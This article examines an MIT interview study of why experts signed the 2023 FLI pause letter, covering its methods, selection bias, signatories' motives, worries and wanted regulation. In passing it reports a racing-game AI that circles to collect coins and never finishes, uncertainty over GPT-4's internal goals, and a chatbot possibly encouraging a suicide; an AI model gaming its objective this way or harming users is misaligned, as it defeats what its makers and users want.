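# Why experts signed the 2023 AI pause letter: the MIT interview study by Struckman and Kupiec

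## The pause letter and how the study was done

In the spring of 2023 Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked a few dozen experts why they had signed "Pause Giant AI Experiments". In this open letter the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked artificial intelligence (AI) companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, thought that the public had lumped the signatories together as believers in the letter, and suspected that this was wrong. They report that almost none of the people they heard from had signed with much hope of a pause, and that most were worried about things other than human extinction.

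### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated the pause letter 22 March 2023. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released GPT-4, a large language model, which is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer. If the labs could not manage that quickly, FLI wanted governments to order a moratorium, or temporary halt.

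The letter asked for much less than a stop to all AI development. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained that other AI research could continue, that people could keep using products already on the market, and that very few developers could train the systems covered by the pause. Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", so FLI suggested pausing training runs that used more than a certain amount of computation, but it did not name a threshold.

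The labs were supposed to spend the six months writing shared safety rules with independent experts, and outside auditors would check that the labs followed them. FLI also wanted researchers to refocus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and aligned. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why an AI system produces its output. Alignment means making a system pursue what its makers or users want. FLI's requests to governments included regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

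FLI justified its demands by arguing that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. It presented the dangers as four questions: should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace us, and risk losing control of our civilization? In 2023, people could already see the harms from propaganda and job losses coming. Replacement by machines and loss of control are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent, severe harm to humanity's future.

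The words "extinction" and "existential" appear nowhere in the body of the letter. FLI's references include both a well-known critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who wrote about present harms, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which is about machines far more capable than people. Struckman and Kupiec, however, treat the letter mainly as a statement about existential risk and contrast it with their interviewees' more immediate worries. This is fair as a description of FLI, whose concern with existential risk is well known, but less fair as a description of the text, because a professor who signed out of concern about propaganda or lost jobs was agreeing with concerns the letter raises.

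### Who wrote it and how many signed

According to FLI's FAQs, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits that work on AI. The other signatories had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. Some difference between what they believed and what the letter said is therefore unsurprising, and the interesting question is how large it was. According to Struckman and Kupiec, FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry before publication, and the students wanted to hear from the early signatories among them.

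Reported counts of the letter's signatures differ. On 29 March, a week after the letter's printed date, the journalist Kahn (2023) reported over 1,100 in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Two days later, Akhil (2023) reported over 30,000 in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*. Struckman and Kupiec give more than 50,000, reached in under two months. The Future of Life Institute's own counter was lower, at 27,565 on 5 May 2023, when the institute made a PDF of the letter, and 31,810 in August 2026. Its highest reading is 33,705, from a February 2026 copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*.

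The signature count fell as well as rose, which suggests that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was removing names. On one of its letter pages, FLI says that it verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each name. The 50,000 figure may count everyone who submitted a name, and the lower figures only those who passed vetting, but this is a guess because Struckman and Kupiec do not say where they got their number.

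The list included false names at first, because people shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready to publish it, and some maliciously added others who had never signed. FLI wrote on 31 March that it had improved its process and that the names at the top of the list were genuine. The students did most of their work from late April, so the false names probably did little harm to their study. The dispute over the total number of signatures doesn't do much harm either, because the students drew on the top of the list. But this means they looked at only a small share of the signatories. Most of the 30,000 or so signed once the letter was already in the news, and they may have had quite different reasons from a researcher who got a personal request from FLI.

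### How Struckman and Kupiec did the study

Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for Alfred Spector's spring 2023 class at MIT on applying data science and AI. They state on the first page that it has not been peer reviewed.

Struckman and Kupiec first emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find publicly. To get more replies, they then wrote to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, since they expected emails between MIT addresses to at least be delivered. They sent 143 emails in total, about 43 of them to the additional MIT group, so about 30% of the people they approached, possibly more, had ties to MIT.

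Thirty-seven people took part, a response rate of 26%. The students spoke with 21 of them and received written answers from the other 16. The group spanned five continents and included retired academics, working researchers, law professors and chief executives. Some were eminent, such as Andrew Barto, who helped to found modern reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. FLI's May 2023 PDF lists both among the prominent signatories.

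The students requested half an hour with each person who agreed to talk, to discuss the letter, how far they agreed with it, their view of AI at present and their hopes for its future. For people without the time, they made two online forms. The longer one had ten open questions, on topics such as what had made the person sign, what outcome they had wanted, and what excited them or made them nervous about AI. It also had ten questions answered with a rating from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The shorter form had the same ten rating questions and one open box for everything else.

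The rating statements were as follows, lightly shortened:

| Subject | Statements to rate from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The respondent | I have a technical understanding of AI |
| The letter | I expected the attention it got; I am satisfied with its public reception; it reflected my own thoughts; its signatories are largely unified in their view of AI |
| The pause | An AI moratorium is necessary; an AI moratorium will happen |
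| AI in general | Artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any task) is likely within a lifetime; AI will probably do mankind more good than harm; unintentionally misaligned AI is a greater concern than maliciously applied AI |

Asking separately whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen was a good decision, because someone can want a moratorium without expecting one. But the wording "will happen" captures what people believed when they filled in the form, which may differ from what they believed when they signed the letter. The statement also gives no length or date, so someone who gave the six-month pause no chance but thought governments would someday halt AI development could honestly have agreed with it.

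None of the ten statements mentions extinction or existential risk. The closest one compares misaligned AI with malicious use, but people can worry about misaligned AI without expecting it to kill everyone. So the claim that most contributors were not mainly afraid of extinction has to rest on the conversations and the open-ended answers. Struckman and Kupiec do not describe how they sorted those answers into themes, and they seldom count them, writing "many", "several" or "more than a few" instead.

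Each interviewee read and approved the way the students had represented them. This is a strength in a paper made up largely of quotations, because it makes outright misquotation unlikely. But most contributors appear under their own names, and academics who check their quotations before publication can remove anything that sounds naive or alarmist. Those who chose to stay anonymous would have felt less pressure to do so.

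One of the interviewees had not signed the letter. Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft vice-president who taught at MIT's business school, spoke to the students about putting AI products on the market. They mention that he was not a signatory when they first quote him, in a passage on malicious use, but he also appears in their discussions of badly paid data labelling and the habits of the technology industry. His remarks in those discussions are not evidence of why anyone signed. Struckman and Kupiec do not make clear whether he is one of the 37.

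### What 37 answers can support

A study like this one is good at finding out which reasons people had for signing. If even one contributor signed while disagreeing with much of the text, then a signature did not always mean agreement, and a larger sample could not change that. Interviews with 37 people from varied backgrounds will also turn up most of the common reasons, and probably a few rare ones.

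The study can't reliably show how common each reason was among all signatories because of selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people who answer differ from the people one wants to know about. Struckman and Kupiec call their sample exceptionally small and point out in a footnote that it leaves out everyone who declined to sign, including people who shared the letter's caution but disliked its solution. The students heard only from early signatories, a large share of them from MIT, who had a findable email address and chose to reply. It is unclear how that choice affected the results. Signatories with mixed feelings may have been glad of the chance to explain them, while those who fully agreed with the letter may have felt that signing was explanation enough, in which case the study exaggerates the doubts. But signatories who had come to regret signing may well have ignored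 the email, which would lead the study to understate them.

Of the 143 people the students approached, 106 never answered. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 35 of the 37 contributors (95%) held some view. From the answers alone, the share among all 143 could be anywhere from 24% (35 people), if none of the 106 held the view, to 99% (141 people), if all of them did.

Those extremes are unlikely. We can also ask how different the people who didn't answer would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In the same hypothetical case, 35 of the 37 who answered held the view. A majority of the 143 is 72 people, so 37 of the 106 who didn't answer, about a third, would also need to hold it. That is a modest assumption when nearly everyone who answered did. If only 20 of the 37 had held the view, a majority would require 52 of the 106, about half, and the conclusion would depend almost entirely on people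 who didn't answer. Near-unanimous findings can therefore hold despite a fair amount of selection bias, at least as claims about the 143, while a finding that "most" contributors thought something is much less secure. This arithmetic doesn't extend either kind of finding to the tens of thousands who signed later.

The study's timing would have been a problem even if everyone invited had responded. Struckman and Kupiec date 24 of the contributions in their reference list, all but one between 20 April and 8 May 2023. (The exception, an interview with the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, is dated 23 March, the day after the date on the letter. This is probably a slip, as the students write that they ran the survey over about three weeks.) By late April the letter had been in the news for a month. Contributors knew that it had drawn enormous attention and fierce criticism, and that no general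 pause had followed.

People tend to explain a past decision in a way that fits what happened next. Somebody who signed in March with a faint hope of a pause could sincerely recall in May that they had never expected one, and somebody who hadn't thought much about publicity could come to feel that it had been the point. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, told Struckman that the letter was "the only way to attract the attention that we have attracted". He could judge that only after the letter had drawn attention. He may have expected as much when he signed, but the students had no record from March to compare his account with.

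## Why they signed and whether they expected a pause

Someone who signs a letter asking for a pause might want the pause, think it necessary, expect it to happen, or agree with the reasons in the text. These attitudes often go together, but a signatory can hold some without the others. O'Callahan (2023), in *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter*, agreed with the text and would have been "delighted" by a pause, but did not expect one.

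The contributors to the MIT study are harder to sort because Struckman and Kupiec often join two attitudes in one sentence. For instance, they write that "more than a few" contributors didn't believe a six-month pause was "realistic or even the right step". This doesn't show how many people had only one of the two doubts.

### Who wanted a pause

Some contributors clearly wanted a pause. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be "a particularly wise decision" to step back and let everybody breathe. Simon Mendelsohn, a software developer at a biomedical research institute, wrote that slowing down would give humanity more time to prepare. An anonymous contributor struggled to think of a time in history when a six-month cool-down wouldn't have helped people adopt a technology better, though that argument would apply to almost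 any technology.

Others signed without wanting what the letter asked for. Alessandro Perilli, the technology executive, said he wasn't "expecting or hoping" for a six-month pause when he signed, and elsewhere he told the students that he didn't want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who directs research at an AI institute at Northeastern University, thought the request "was not the right one".

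It is less clear whether anyone thought a pause was necessary. Reiner called it wise, which is a weaker claim, and the students quote nobody who called it necessary. James Koppel, a researcher on programming tools, comes closest, because he thinks systems more powerful than GPT-4 are not safe to develop at all. He would presumably consider six months far too short.

### Who expected one

The students are much firmer about expectations, writing of the pause that "no signatories we spoke to had strong confidence in its realism". They rely heavily on Perilli, who said he didn't believe that anybody who signed would actually expect a six-month pause. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers said the probability was "probably not high", because the companies don't trust one another to stop. Only these two contributors speak directly about the odds in the paper. For the rest, the reader has to rely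 on the students' summary.

Perilli was guessing about thousands of strangers. The students comment that he "had it right", but in the next sentence they write that "very few" contributors signed because they thought the letter might lead to the pause. If that summary is accurate, a few did sign for that reason, so Perilli was slightly wrong even about the students' own small group.

How many is "very few"? Struckman and Kupiec give no number for this or for any of the other attitudes. They also changed their wording when they condensed the paper into a short article for a computing magazine:

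| Attitude | Full paper | Short article |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting a pause | "Many" identified with the call for one, which becomes "some" a paragraph later | "Many" did not advocate one |
| Thinking a pause necessary | No statement | No statement |
| Expecting a pause | "Almost none" signed with considerable hope of one | "Many" did not anticipate one |
| Agreeing with the text | All agreed "to some extent", but "few" said they signed because they agreed with all or most of it | "Most" were in line with its spirit |
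| Thinking development too fast | Every signatory | All interviewees |

The short article makes a weaker claim than the full paper about whether signatories expected a pause. Its "many" could mean 20 of the 37 people, whereas the full paper's "almost none" with much hope suggests that well over 30 had little or none. The short article also mentions the people who didn't advocate a pause but leaves out the many who identified with the call for one. Both accounts can be true of the same 37 people, but someone who read only the short article would probably think the signatories were less supportive of a pause than the full paper suggests.

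The students collected ratings of whether a moratorium was necessary and whether one would happen. The ratings could have settled some of this, but the students show them only as charts in an appendix, without giving figures or discussing them in the text. The charts probably don't cover everyone, because the written forms were for people who had no time to talk. The ratings may come from only the 16 contributors who answered in writing.

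The study supports the claim that hardly any contributors thought a pause likely, but not that they all thought it impossible. Someone who gave the pause a one-in-five chance would have had no "strong confidence" in it, and arguably no "considerable hope", yet could still have signed partly because of that chance.

A signatory could doubt that a pause would happen and still agree with the letter. The Future of Life Institute ended it by pointing out that society had paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, and added, "We can do so here." The claim is that people are able to pause, so Kuipers could accept it and still predict that the companies wouldn't.

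### Who agreed with the text

The Future of Life Institute had acknowledged in its FAQs that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent", but the computer scientist Moshe Vardi went much further and "disagreed with almost every line". Baeza-Yates objected to the letter's reasons as well as its request. An anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter and didn't "buy into it all".

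These three cases are the most striking in the paper, and it would be a mistake to treat them as typical. The students say that all their contributors agreed with the letter to some extent and thought it valuable. They also say that few people claimed to sign *because* they agreed with all or even most of it, but this is about motives. A contributor could agree with most of the letter and still say they signed to get regulators to act.

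The disagreement the students stress most is over catastrophe. They report that a "large majority" did not envision what one anonymous contributor called the "apocalyptic scenario" in some parts of the letter. A person could reject those parts and accept the rest, including the complaint about an out-of-control race between the labs.

### The complaint they shared

According to the students, every signatory they heard from thought AI development was moving too fast. They quote Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT and once spent a year as a visiting researcher at OpenAI, as saying that developing AI at this speed "is probably not the right model for the present time".

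The companies had been open about their hurry. In February 2023, when Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine built on ChatGPT, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today". Google's management declared a "Code Red" and set up a faster review process for releasing AI products.

Isola could see why developers work this way, since moving fast can be the quickest way to solve problems and consequences are hard to anticipate. He said many people take the pragmatic view that regulation has to wait for the first catastrophe. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics and AI laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, thought this view dangerous. Software developers normally release something, see what works and what doesn't, and revise it. That works when mistakes are recoverable, but Rosman thought there was a possible future in which "you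 only have one shot at getting something right".

This finding is less exposed to selection bias than the others because it was unanimous. It is also the least surprising, since someone who thought AI was developing at a good pace would have had little reason to sign.

FLI wanted to pause training, but several contributors were at least as bothered by how quickly companies were releasing existing systems to the public. Rosman called the industry's approach to deployment "pretty reckless" and complained that companies doubled down even when their prototypes did ridiculous things. The pause would not have affected existing products, so a person could consistently think that AI was moving much too fast and that FLI had proposed the wrong remedy.

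### Whom they hoped to reach

Few contributors expected the pause. According to Struckman and Kupiec, they signed to make a public statement aimed at three audiences: developers, regulators and the public. Many contributors had more than one of these audiences in mind.

The hope for developers depends on a view of why they were racing. Isola blamed competition, including "incentives toward power" as well as money. Kuipers said that the companies were "not actively interested in destroying the world" but couldn't trust one another to stop. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground, so without trust they all keep going. The students call this pressure Moloch, after the monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. This framing is more theirs than their contributors', since the only person they credit with using the name is Max Tegmark,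 FLI's president, in a podcast interview.

Reiner thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". The idea seems to be that a company that delays a product on its own looks as if it has fallen behind, but after a thousand experts have publicly asked for caution, it can present the delay as responsible. This doesn't require a pause, only that a few companies each take a bit longer. Reiner believed companies had slowed down, though he admitted it was impossible to know, and the students offer no other evidence of it.

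Perilli thought this was hopeless. He said the people at these companies had a once-in-a-lifetime chance to be the one who delivers artificial general intelligence, and he didn't believe they would let a group of researchers or ethicists get in the way. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the cover Reiner described helps a company that already wants to be careful, and Perilli was describing people who don't.

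Signatories who had given up on persuading developers could still hope that governments would compel them. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England in Bristol, told the students, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Alessandro Saffiotti, who heads a robotics laboratory at Örebro University in Sweden, hoped to alert politicians and the public to the dangers of large language models.

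Winfield gave a similar account outside the study. In UWE Bristol's *Professor of Robot Ethics Alan Winfield shares his views on AI advancements*, he said he had signed because "we should be calling out the dangers", and he was pleased the letter had caught the world's attention. When the interviewer asked how to limit the power of AI, he proposed watermarks on AI-generated material and, ultimately, regulation. He did not bring up the pause. This is decent evidence that the students represented him fairly, though he gave this interview, like the one for the study, after the letter had become famous.

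Contributors disagreed about how much to expect from governments. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, wrote that governments "generally don't understand tech except as a generator of tax revenues" and that they can't even collect those properly. Isola was encouraged by how quickly the US government was moving. "They'll probably mess it up," he said, "but it's better than ignoring it."

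It seemed to the students that every interviewee had signed at least partly in the hope of improving the public's understanding of AI. Chuck Anderson, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, had worried for years that poorly reviewed publications and the popular press were misleading people about what AI could do and leaving out its potential harms. Despite his objections to the text, Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many tech leaders said that "AI is too important to leave it to the free market".

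Two contributors with very different worries both wanted the public to pay attention to AI risks. Koppel worries most about existential risk and would do a lot to "convince one person to take AI risks more seriously". Joe Kwon works on the more immediate problem of making models behave as expected in new situations. He knew when he signed that he would be "happy with side-effects of the letter calling public attention to risks", even if the moratorium failed. Koppel said the letter was meant to get as many people as possible on board with "some common ground", which helps explain how it attracted both of them.

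### Signing without expecting to get the pause

People often ask for things they don't expect to get, though signing such a demand can look odd or even dishonest. A union may ask for a 10% raise in the hope of getting 4%, and some people vote for a candidate who is sure to lose so that the winner will notice how many votes the loser got.

One signature hardly changes the odds of a pause, whatever those odds are. So for most signatories, the decision should depend on the other effects of signing, such as publicity or pressure on regulators, and on the drawbacks, such as seeming to endorse claims they think are false. Kwon's remark fits this reasoning well. If the other effects outweigh the drawbacks, signing makes sense even if there is no chance of a pause.

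Rosman justified his signature differently, on the grounds that he agreed with the letter as a whole. He said that nobody who signs such a letter agrees with all of it, but that he had weighed it up and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

Struckman and Kupiec present Rosman's remark as the consensus of their contributors. It probably describes many of them, but it can't describe Vardi. If he disagreed with almost every line, judging the letter by the average of its lines should have put him off signing. The remark doesn't fit Baeza-Yates either, who rejected both the letter's request and its reasons. He explained that "given the main signatories", the letter had "a potential for public impact". Like Kwon, he was judging the letter's likely effect, which depended more on the names at the top of the list than on anything the letter said.

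That is a riskier way to decide. Kwon wanted the public to pay attention to the dangers of AI, which the letter plainly called for. Baeza-Yates was helping to publicise reasons he thought were wrong, so his signature did good only if the discussion that followed moved on to better ones. The anonymous signatory who hadn't read the whole letter couldn't weigh it up as Rosman did.

Signing for publicity also makes sense only if one expects publicity. The students asked people to rate a statement about whether they had expected the amount of attention the letter received. High ratings would have supported the contributors' account of their own motives, while low ratings would have suggested that some of them came to see attention as the purpose only after the letter had attracted so much. The ratings are in the appendix with the other charts, and the students don't discuss them.

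## What worried them and what they wanted done

All the experts interviewed thought AI development was moving too fast, because companies were rushing to release systems that nobody understood. Struckman and Kupiec trace all the experts' other worries back to this one.

### "Bad engineering"

The problem has two technical parts, interpretability and alignment. On interpretability, the students cite an exchange between two computer scientists. Stuart Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed internal goals of its own and was acting on them. Bubeck replied, "We have no idea." (The students place Bubeck at OpenAI, but he worked at Microsoft at the time.)

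Alignment is difficult partly because people are bad at specifying what they want. The students give the example of an AI system told to maximise its score in a racing game. It may drive in circles, collecting coins that keep reappearing, and never finish the course. Andrew Barto described the general problem: "You ask for something, but not what you should have asked for." The system then finds the best way to satisfy the request, and nobody knows in advance what that will be.

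These difficulties matter much more once the systems leave the laboratory. Alan Winfield, the robot ethicist, was disturbed that, to make money, companies released products they didn't understand. "All of this is just bad engineering," he said. Careful engineering takes time, and he asked the students to imagine "move fast and break things" as a motto for the railways. Barto made a similar comparison with civil engineers, saying that an engineer who comes up with a new way to build a bridge won't "just build a bridge and let the public try it".

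The comparison may even overstate how well AI developers understand what they build. A civil engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear before anyone crosses it, but the contributor Arvind Tiwary complained that developers build the most advanced AI systems with "trial and error and no theory".

Some of the worries in the paper probably don't stem from this. If a fraudster asks a chatbot for a convincing phishing email and gets one, the system has done what its user wanted. A perfectly understood and reliable system would also replace more workers than an erratic one. Haste makes both problems worse by giving society less time to prepare, but better interpretability would not solve either.

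### The harms they feared

Struckman and Kupiec divide the harms into direct and indirect effects. Direct effects come from what AI systems do, or what people do with them. Indirect effects come from the way companies build the systems and from the changes they bring to society. The students don't count how many people raised each worry, but their wording gives a rough idea:

| Effect | Worry | Contributors who shared it |
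|---|---|---|
| Direct | Misinformation and manipulation | "Multiple" |
| Direct | Emotional attachment to chatbots | "Several" |
| Direct | Loss of trust | "Several" |
| Direct | Malicious use | "Many" |
| Indirect | Job loss | "Most" |
| Indirect | Exploited workers and cultural dominance | "Multiple" |
| Indirect | Concentrated power | "Many" |
| Indirect | Environmental cost | "Very few" |

On misinformation, Barto feared that propagandists would use AI to "manipulate the political landscape". John Edwards, the emeritus professor at Aston, went further, imagining a world in which nobody could believe anything, even true reports, unless it was said face to face.

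Camilo Rojas, a researcher at MIT's Media Lab, objected to products that present ChatGPT as a "coach", because people form strong bonds with their coaches. He worried that such a system could hurt someone's feelings or damage their relationships without anyone intending it. Ricardo Baeza-Yates brought up a person in Belgium who had died by suicide, possibly after encouragement from a chatbot.

The contributors' examples of malicious use range from petty crime to war, and include catastrophes that would fall well short of extinction. Moshe Vardi expected more and better phishing emails. Benjamin Rosman thought criminals would clone people's voices to fake kidnappings and demand ransoms. Phillip Isola worried most about weapons, because the country with the most powerful AI would have an advantage and others would race to catch up. Rosman also feared that people might use AI to make toxic agents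 "that could kill large amounts of people".

Job loss was the most widespread worry, although Struckman and Kupiec are inconsistent about how many interviewees shared it. In the full paper, they write that most interviewees mentioned it, but also that all respondents were unnerved by the coming changes. In their short article for the magazine Communications of the ACM, they call the experts "universally concerned". "Most" is the safer reading. Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student at MIT, felt "vaguely threatened" because he writes and does mathematics, and AI only needs to be good enough to replace people in many jobs. Rosman feared that mass unemployment would leave many people with no stake in society's success, and that this could end in violence.

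Struckman and Kupiec use the term "AI colonialism" for two different complaints, one about exploited workers and the other about culture. Winfield was angry that technology companies outsource content moderation to poorer countries, where people spend hours a day looking at traumatic material for low pay and without psychological support. Alessandro Perilli didn't want people around the world to use an AI system in Microsoft Office that reflected the outlook of a few young men from top universities.

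Peter Reiner thought a handful of companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation states. Winfield added that they were making vast amounts of money from publicly funded science. Winfield was one of the few who raised the environment, and thought it absurd to pursue ever more complex AI during a climate emergency. Tiwary sent the students a paper estimating that ChatGPT uses half a litre of water to answer 20 to 50 questions.

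### How many feared extinction

Struckman and Kupiec's list of harms has no separate heading for existential risk. They report that a few contributors shared FLI's focus on it, while many were far more preoccupied with present problems. Their strongest claim is that a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario", but that wording comes from one anonymous contributor, and others might have put it quite differently.

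James Koppel, who feared extinction above all, thought that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build it. Vardi, the students' main example of a contributor preoccupied with the present, told them that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people must deal with "the clear and present danger". But he declined to give an opinion on existential risk and said he was "not saying whether it's coming or not".

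Someone who signed mainly for other reasons could still have taken the risk of extinction seriously. For example, a contributor might have thought that AI had a 5% chance of wiping out humanity, but signed because misinformation was already spreading and regulators could do something about it. This person wouldn't "envision" an apocalypse, in the sense of expecting one, but their estimate would be five times the risk that Koppel considered sufficient reason to stop.

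The interviewees may also have had more to say about extinction than the students heard. The students write in Communications of the ACM that they did the interviews to understand the experts' "concerns beyond existential threats", and in the full paper that they talked with each signatory about the "immediate and non-theoretical" aspects of AI. One interviewee, the philosopher Steve Petersen of Niagara University, had recently been working on the risk from superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The students quote him on the benefits of AI and on teaching, but not on that risk.

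In larger surveys of AI researchers, the worries they report depend heavily on the question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed a survey to nearly 100,000 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% of the 3,718 people who answered named existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%), and only 1.3% named environmental harm, so the order is fairly similar to the one in the MIT study.

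Karanam, a member of the same team, warned in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the low figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story". The researchers counted worries about aligning and controlling AI separately, and these came to another 4.0%.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked for probabilities instead in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, about half a year after the MIT interviews, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. In one version, respondents were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views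 on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The two surveys are compatible, though their results seem to conflict. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and thinks widespread misinformation is certain may well name misinformation when allowed only one worry. People can also agree with two statements that seem to conflict. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both.

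None of these figures can be applied to the MIT contributors, because the students collected reasons and worries, not probabilities. The contributors had also all signed a public warning about AI, and they included philosophers, law professors and executives as well as AI researchers. Who answers can make a large difference. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median answer from a Harvard audience to an adapted version of the extinction question was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. That audience had chosen to attend, though the wording and date of the question also differed.

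The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues makes the students' finding less surprising. Even if signatories had been ten times as likely as the researchers in that survey to name existential risk as their top worry, only about a third of signatories would have named it.

The contributors shared a complaint about how quickly AI is advancing, and experts' estimates of the risk also depend on that speed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists explained that rapid progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt.

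### What they wanted done

No respondent thought AI could be left entirely to the free market, but they agreed on little else about regulation. The students concede in Communications of the ACM that the experts "did not have clear proposals". Most respondents did not want to get rid of AI, and all of them were hopeful about some part of the field. Isola, for example, was hopeful about drug discovery.

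Perilli's proposal was among the mildest. He wanted regulation that would allow inspection of the data and methods behind newly released models, but he didn't want it to be so burdensome that no company would sell an AI model. Winfield and Vardi denied that regulation has to stifle innovation, and Winfield cited aviation, which he thought regulation had made both innovative and safe.

Rosman wanted oversight committees and more transparency, and he saw no need for the public to have access to the largest models. He also suggested limiting the size of models trained for certain domains. Isola would have been more comfortable if AI development happened only in research, though he admitted that research and business are hard to separate. Barto wanted strong rules for industry that would not apply to research.

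Vardi, Isola and an anonymous contributor went further and mentioned controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons, though they weren't equally sure about the idea. Koppel went furthest, objecting to any system beyond GPT-4. Wanting at least a slowdown is no longer unusual among researchers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But that figure combines both groups, and only those who want to stop are close to Koppel's position.

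The remedies partly follow from the worries. Keeping the largest models away from the public would hinder fraudsters, but it wouldn't reassure someone who fears that developers will lose control of their own systems. For that person, the danger begins in training, where both FLI and Koppel wanted to intervene. Limiting access could also increase the concentration of power that troubled Reiner, if only a few companies could use the most powerful models.

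Job loss was the most widespread worry, but the proposed remedies addressed it least. The regulations that contributors suggested might delay it, but none would help people who lose their jobs. Rosman thought it unrealistic to expect society to retrain them all. Alejandro Bernardin, a computational biologist in Chile, feared that one big company could end up with all the jobs and all the money, and said "we don't have a better way to distribute this money".

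The students found much more agreement about the culture of computing. They write that every expert wanted the field to "slow down, forget the tech for a moment, and consider its context". This consensus is less impressive than it sounds, because the phrase is the students' own and is vague enough for both Perilli and Koppel to accept.

Barto recalled that in the early days of reinforcement learning it was exciting when a system did something unexpected, but said "it doesn't seem so cool when it's available to the world". He wanted more work on AI that people can explain. Struckman and Kupiec cite an estimate from *Time* magazine that only 80 to 120 researchers in the world were working full-time on alignment, while thousands of engineers were making AI more capable.

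Chuck Anderson thought the problem began with teaching, since many courses teach students to apply deep-learning software without explaining in detail how it works. Petersen wanted even technical universities like MIT to require some philosophy classes. He said people who work hard to gain power over a technology don't think as much about what they want to do with it.

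## What other signatories, the organisers and critics said

Nearly all the contributors answered after the pause letter had become famous and no pause had followed. Earlier, some signatories had publicly explained why they signed, when the letter was already in the news but they could not yet know how the companies or governments would respond.

### What signatories said at the time

Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave a national radio interview on 29 March 2023, the day the letter made headlines (transcript in Alabama Public Radio's *An open letter signed by tech leaders, researchers proposes delaying AI development*, 2023). When the host asked what incentive the companies had to listen, Stone could name only the developers' own moral compass. He said we were "not likely to see the effect that the letter is directly calling for", but thought the letter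 would raise public awareness.

Alessandro Perilli told the MIT students much the same thing weeks later, when he could have been adjusting his reasons to fit what had happened. Stone's interview is good evidence that some people really signed for the publicity with little hope of a pause, because he spoke too early to have adjusted his reasons that way, at least about the pause.

Stone wanted the pause, "if enforceable". He thought it would let things settle and give academics time to teach the public what these systems can't do. He compared the speed of development to going straight from inventing the Model T to a national highway system with cars doing 80 miles an hour. The harms he cited involved political persuasion and intellectual property. He told WIRED at the time that he was not personally concerned about existential dangers.

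Yoshua Bengio, one of the experts FLI had consulted on the draft, explained his decision soon after signing in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that he had signed "to alert the public" to the need to slow down. He called the hope of convincing the technology companies to pause "slim", but thought it worth starting a discussion that included all of society.

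On existential risk, Bengio wrote that he was "not aligned" with much of the writing associated with longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. He wanted to weigh long-term risks by their probability, without neglecting harm to people alive today. But he also warned that somebody might develop dangerous autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human goals, and he thought that risk was important to study.

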